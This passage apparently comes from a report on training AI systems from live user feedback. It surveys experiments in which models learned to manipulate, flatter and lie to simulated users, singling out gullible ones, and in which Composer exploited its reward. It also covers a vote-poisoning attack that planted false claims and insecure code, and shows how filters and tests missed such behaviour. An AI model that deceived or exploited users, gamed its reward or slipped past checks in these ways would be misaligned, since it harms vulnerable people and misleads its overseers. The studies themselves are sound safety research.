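Longer tasks will delay even the ordinary signals. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. The feedback will be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished task rather than a single edit. If a task takes six hours, though, a five-hour cycle will replace the model before the user has seen the result. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle to keep training stable while it looked for the right settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it.

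Credit assignment, which means working out which part of the work earned the reward, also becomes harder. Suppose an agent misreads the request at step 12, does the remaining 288 steps competently, and the user rejects the result. A single negative reward makes all 300 steps less likely, including the competent ones. Cursor reports that this was an increasing problem for Composer 2.5, whose attempts at a task could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The company introduced a method called targeted reinforcement learning with textual feedback, which gives the model more to learn from than a single reward at the end.

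### From Composer to Grok

Cursor's newest models put more weight on long tasks. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. Users' behaviour therefore still shaped the model, but through a stored dataset. The reinforcement learning used constructed environments. For each one, engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment. Some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make.

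Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer reinforcement learning run for the later model, concentrated on problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions live RL. Cursor said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, so it may still use live RL for those. The move towards constructed environments makes sense for long tasks, because an automatic check can judge many attempts at once, while a user would have to wait hours for each one.

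The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 30 November 2026) reports that the product had become Grok Build but had kept the software that connects its models to their tools. SpaceX therefore has a working system for live RL and much more computing power for simulation.

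## Experiments with manipulable and hostile users

Composer exploited weaknesses in how Cursor calculated its reward, and a chatbot trained on users' approval can similarly exploit users' weaknesses, by misleading or encouraging people who will reward it for doing so. Users can also exploit the training by voting for answers they know to be false or harmful. Researchers have produced both problems in experiments with small models, mostly using simulated users.

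### How a model learned to manipulate simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the model on them with KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each example. They began the next round with the updated model, so, as in live RL, it kept learning from reactions to its own latest answers.

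They tried this in four settings, each with simulated users who rewarded something harmful.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the urge and leave out the risks |
| Booking tickets and tables | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan or carry on as if nothing had happened |
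| Advice on risky acts | Advice that led them to take the risk, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, told her it wasn't stealing and explained how to avoid being noticed. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the error message, so they couldn't immediately tell that the model was lying.

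The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost never shown it, except sometimes when advising on risky acts. KTO could learn only from random variation in the model's own replies. Slightly more encouraging replies presumably earned slightly better ratings, so each round made the model a little more encouraging. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

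### Why the model singles out a few users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice more than encouragement, so Williams and colleagues added users who rewarded good advice. The model could read a short profile that described each user as gullible, dependent on the chatbot or independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

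Suppose, as an invented example, that independent users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 3, while gullible users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns the most reward by giving sound advice to independent users and encouragement to gullible ones.

| Policy | Average rating when 2% of users are gullible |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
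| Encouragement for everyone | 3.12 |
| Encouragement for gullible users, sound advice for the rest | 8.02 |

Targeting gives the highest average however few gullible users there are, as long as the model can recognise them. It raises the average by only 0.1 points over sound advice for everyone, so the company's satisfaction figures would hardly change. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find only two bad ones on average.

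In another test, the profiles differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described character. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. When both groups started with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

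A model can't target paid annotators in this way, because it generally knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. In the example, a model that can't tell its raters apart has to treat them all alike, and encouragement increases its reward only if more than half of them are gullible. It can still exploit a weakness that many annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. An annotator who also writes the prompts is easier to target, because the conversation reveals something about them. The model doesn't need to identify an AI judge, because the same judge with the same weaknesses rates every answer.

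### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. This may be because general examples of safe answers give the model little guidance on how to treat the users who reward unsafe ones.

The second was to have an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version tested worked reliably, and sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. A filter removes the conversations that the judge recognises as harmful but leaves borderline ones, and if users rate those highly, training still moves the model towards harmful behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most other attempts to train models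 not to manipulate have had mixed success, and that rewarding true statements can also reward deception that is harder to detect.

AI judges also have difficulty recognising when a reply exploits someone's weakness. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that had been instructed, but not trained, to promote one of two options to customers. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. A model told to promote the voucher cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it. Fourteen of the models promoted the option they had been told to, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles to promote their option.

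The researchers then tested whether software could distinguish sales talk that exploited the customer's situation from other sales talk. AI judges without special training averaged 62 per cent accuracy at best, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Classifiers trained for the task reached 79 per cent, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability not covered in their training. An ordinary AI judge used to filter training data would therefore probably miss many exploitative replies.

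Standard tests also failed to detect the change in Williams and colleagues' models. Training on exploitable users often had no effect on scores for sycophancy or toxicity, even when every user was exploitable. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the scores in the therapy setting matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations. This is probably because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Outside testers can't easily supply those cues, because only the company has the conversations the model learned from.

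Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before answering, it almost always used them to justify harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded any reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that, in other experiments, motivated reasoning increased steadily during reinforcement learning. It appeared whether training had favoured safe or risky choices, as long as the model was later instructed to do the opposite.

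### What simulated users can and can't show

No real person took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues agree that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and risky acts led to good experiences. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. A small minority of users who reward harmful answers would be enough for it to emerge. Such users could exist because people like agreement, judge answers before the consequences arrive and can't see everything a chatbot does. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and, in settings such as addiction, hard to justify ethically.

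The reply is partly convincing. People do approve of answers that serve them badly, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct. But the simulation made targeting easy to learn, because every exploitable user had a recognisable trait and rated every conversation consistently. Real users seldom give ratings, and the cues in their messages are much less clear, so the signal from 2 per cent of them could be lost in the noise. A company with millions of conversations might still have enough data for a model to learn from it.

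Williams and colleagues also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved products trained on user feedback, including Chai. They suggest that Chai's training for engagement could have contributed to one case, but they do not show that it did.

Later work has not settled how common the problem would be. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct act as a therapist for simulated users, some of whom held biased beliefs and rated its answers accordingly. The team used KTO to train the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then ran a general test of deception. The model answered deceptively 27.9 per cent of the time when no users were biased and 31.1 per cent of the time when 10 per cent were. The percentages imply a test of fewer than 200 questions, so a difference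 of three points could easily be chance. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, the score fell from 48.0 to 41.4 when only 5 per cent of users were biased. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't capture the variety of real users, and suggest trials with real people.

### Ratings that come after the outcome

Manipulation earns good ratings partly because users rate an answer before they see its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested showing raters a simulated outcome first. In the main test, a chatbot advised simulated customers who were choosing between three products. The chatbot could see every feature of the products, but the customers had to ask about them.

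The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $400 and the customer bought a suitable one for $500, the score was 0.8.

When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training made them more satisfied but pushed the average score below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. Both satisfaction and the score rose when customers instead rated the chatbot after learning how the purchase turned out. The later ratings helped with both PPO and DPO, and the chatbot trained on them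 also did better in a study with human participants.

The method works because the model that simulates the outcome doesn't see the chatbot's sales talk. The simulation may be wrong about a product, but exaggerating can't change the simulated outcome, so training no longer rewards it. Developers also don't have to wait for real outcomes, which could take weeks.

Simulating outcomes works better for purchases than for therapy, because a simulator can look up whether a television has a feature but has to guess what will happen if a model encourages a gambler. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces similar problems to rewarding a model for changing someone's beliefs without specifying how it may do so. Better-informed ratings would not fix that kind of reward.

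### When users try to mislead the model

A hostile user can do damage even if the model does not tend to manipulate people. Companies have had three reasons to think such damage unlikely. Other people's votes should outweigh a few malicious ones, preference training seems to change style more than knowledge, and users can vote only on answers the model itself wrote.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by an ordinary user, who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker gets the model to produce a false or harmful answer some of the time, then votes for it whenever it appears. The researchers simulated the resulting logs and trained the chat model Zephyr on them with KTO. In the standard version, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback.

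| What the attacker promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 5% before, up to 65% after | Little change |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Little change |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The figures measure how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer. A multiple-choice question lists the false claim as an option, so the model only has to pick it, whereas an open question requires the model to produce the claim unprompted. On open questions, the model mostly answered as it would have before. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, the false claim about the animal appeared in only 16 per cent of open answers.

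Insecure code was different, probably because the model could already write both the safe and unsafe versions of the program, so the votes only had to change which one it wrote more often. The unsafe version didn't check the identity of the website it connected to. Such a program still runs, so a user might not notice the problem. The attack is therefore a more realistic threat to coding assistants than to a chatbot's knowledge of facts.

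Adding honest votes gave little protection. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. They say this is because the malicious examples all push the model towards the same answer, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. They did not test how far this holds, and 100 malicious votes could have less effect at a large company, which might train on millions.

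The training method also made a large difference. After DPO training on the same malicious examples, the model chose the false claim about the animal in 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5 per cent of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the result for KTO, but KTO's multiple-choice figure was between 51 and 65 per cent. The experiment shows that DPO does not block the attack completely, but it does not show that DPO is as vulnerable as KTO.

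Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed after any of these attacks, so a company that checked only for a loss of ability would miss them. The results come from small open models without the safeguards that a commercial service may have. A company that monitored votes could easily spot hundreds from one account for the same odd claim.

### BlenderBot 3x: learning from real hostile users

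Meta faced real hostile users in August 2022, when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta planned to use their conversations to improve the chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the training would be done in large batches, not live, and would need methods that could withstand hostile behaviour.

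Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30 per cent of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. Paid crowdworkers judged 23 per cent of users' messages in the hostile conversations inappropriate, compared with 2.4 per cent of the chatbot's. The number of hostile users depended partly on publicity. A small trial before the launch attracted far fewer, and many more arrived after news reports and social media posts about the chatbot.

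Users were more honest in their votes than in their messages, but the votes were not very accurate. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers approved of 92 per cent of the replies that users had liked and 85 per cent of those without a vote. In hostile conversations, the figures were 81 and 77 per cent, so a thumbs-up there was weak evidence of quality. Crowdworkers also approved of 53 per cent of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

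The team trained several reward models to tell good replies from bad ones.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| About 94,000 votes from users | 80.7% |
| The same votes, without those from unreliable users | 82.0% |
| About 23,000 labels from crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and the filtered votes | 89.2% |

A reward model trained on paid labels was much better than one trained on four times as many free user votes, and adding the votes to the paid labels barely improved it. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. Even so, it suggests that removing hostile voters fixes only a small part of what is wrong with users' votes.

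The team then used a reward model to mark the chatbot's replies as good or bad, and trained the chatbot to write more of the good ones and fewer of the bad. They left out good marks from any user whose conversation contained unsafe messages. After three rounds, crowdworkers approved of 94.4 per cent of replies from the new version, BlenderBot 3x, up from 85.3 per cent. Real users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5 per cent of its replies, compared with 2.1 per cent before.

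Those tests used mostly harmless conversations. In an experiment with a smaller version, the same kind of training did not make the chatbot safer, and the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64 to 60 per cent. The researchers fixed this by adding examples in which the chatbot politely changed the subject, and examples of harmless conversations in which it should not. An automatic classifier then rated more than 99 per cent of replies safe. Xu and colleagues say that problems remained. Nonsensical and off-topic replies were still the most common faults.

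### Judging the voter as well as the vote

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the filter for unreliable users. It relies on hostile users' tendency to be hostile repeatedly. The researchers divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeat this until every label has a prediction. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, they remove all of that user's data. They then remove any remaining labels that look wrong.

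They tested this by training a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Half the users were simulated trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels. Without any filter, the classifier was wrong 31 per cent of the time. Removing suspicious labels one at a time cut this to 19 per cent, and judging users as well cut it to 12 per cent. Removing all the trolls' data and nothing else would have cut it to 8 per cent.

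The method failed against trolls who submitted only cleverly worded unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. The error rate rose from 21 per cent without a filter to 28 per cent with the filter that had worked best elsewhere. No honest user had supplied similar messages with correct labels, so the model had nothing to compare them with. An attacker who votes for insecure code could be similarly hard to catch, since few honest users vote on that flaw.

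Limiting how many votes each account can contribute makes attacks harder without requiring the developer to recognise false votes. If an attack needs 100 examples and a developer uses at most five from each account, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The limit might do little harm to training, since Meta's work with WildChat suggests that data from many users is more useful. A developer can also check new code for known security flaws before accepting votes on it. Both measures are easier with batch training, which leaves time to investigate suspicious accounts before their votes affect the model.

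None of these filters would catch the users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because those users voted sincerely. A gullible user who thanks a chatbot for bad advice may vote only once and has no record of dishonesty. Williams and colleagues recommend that the company closely inspect suspicious answers from its own training conversations and build tests for this problem.

One such test is to ask the model the same question with different descriptions of the user and compare its answers, as the researchers did with their own models. A large difference between the advice for a dependent user and an independent one would reveal the targeting. But developers can vary only the traits they think of, and few would think to test whether a chatbot gives worse advice to users with an arbitrary trait, such as liking red.
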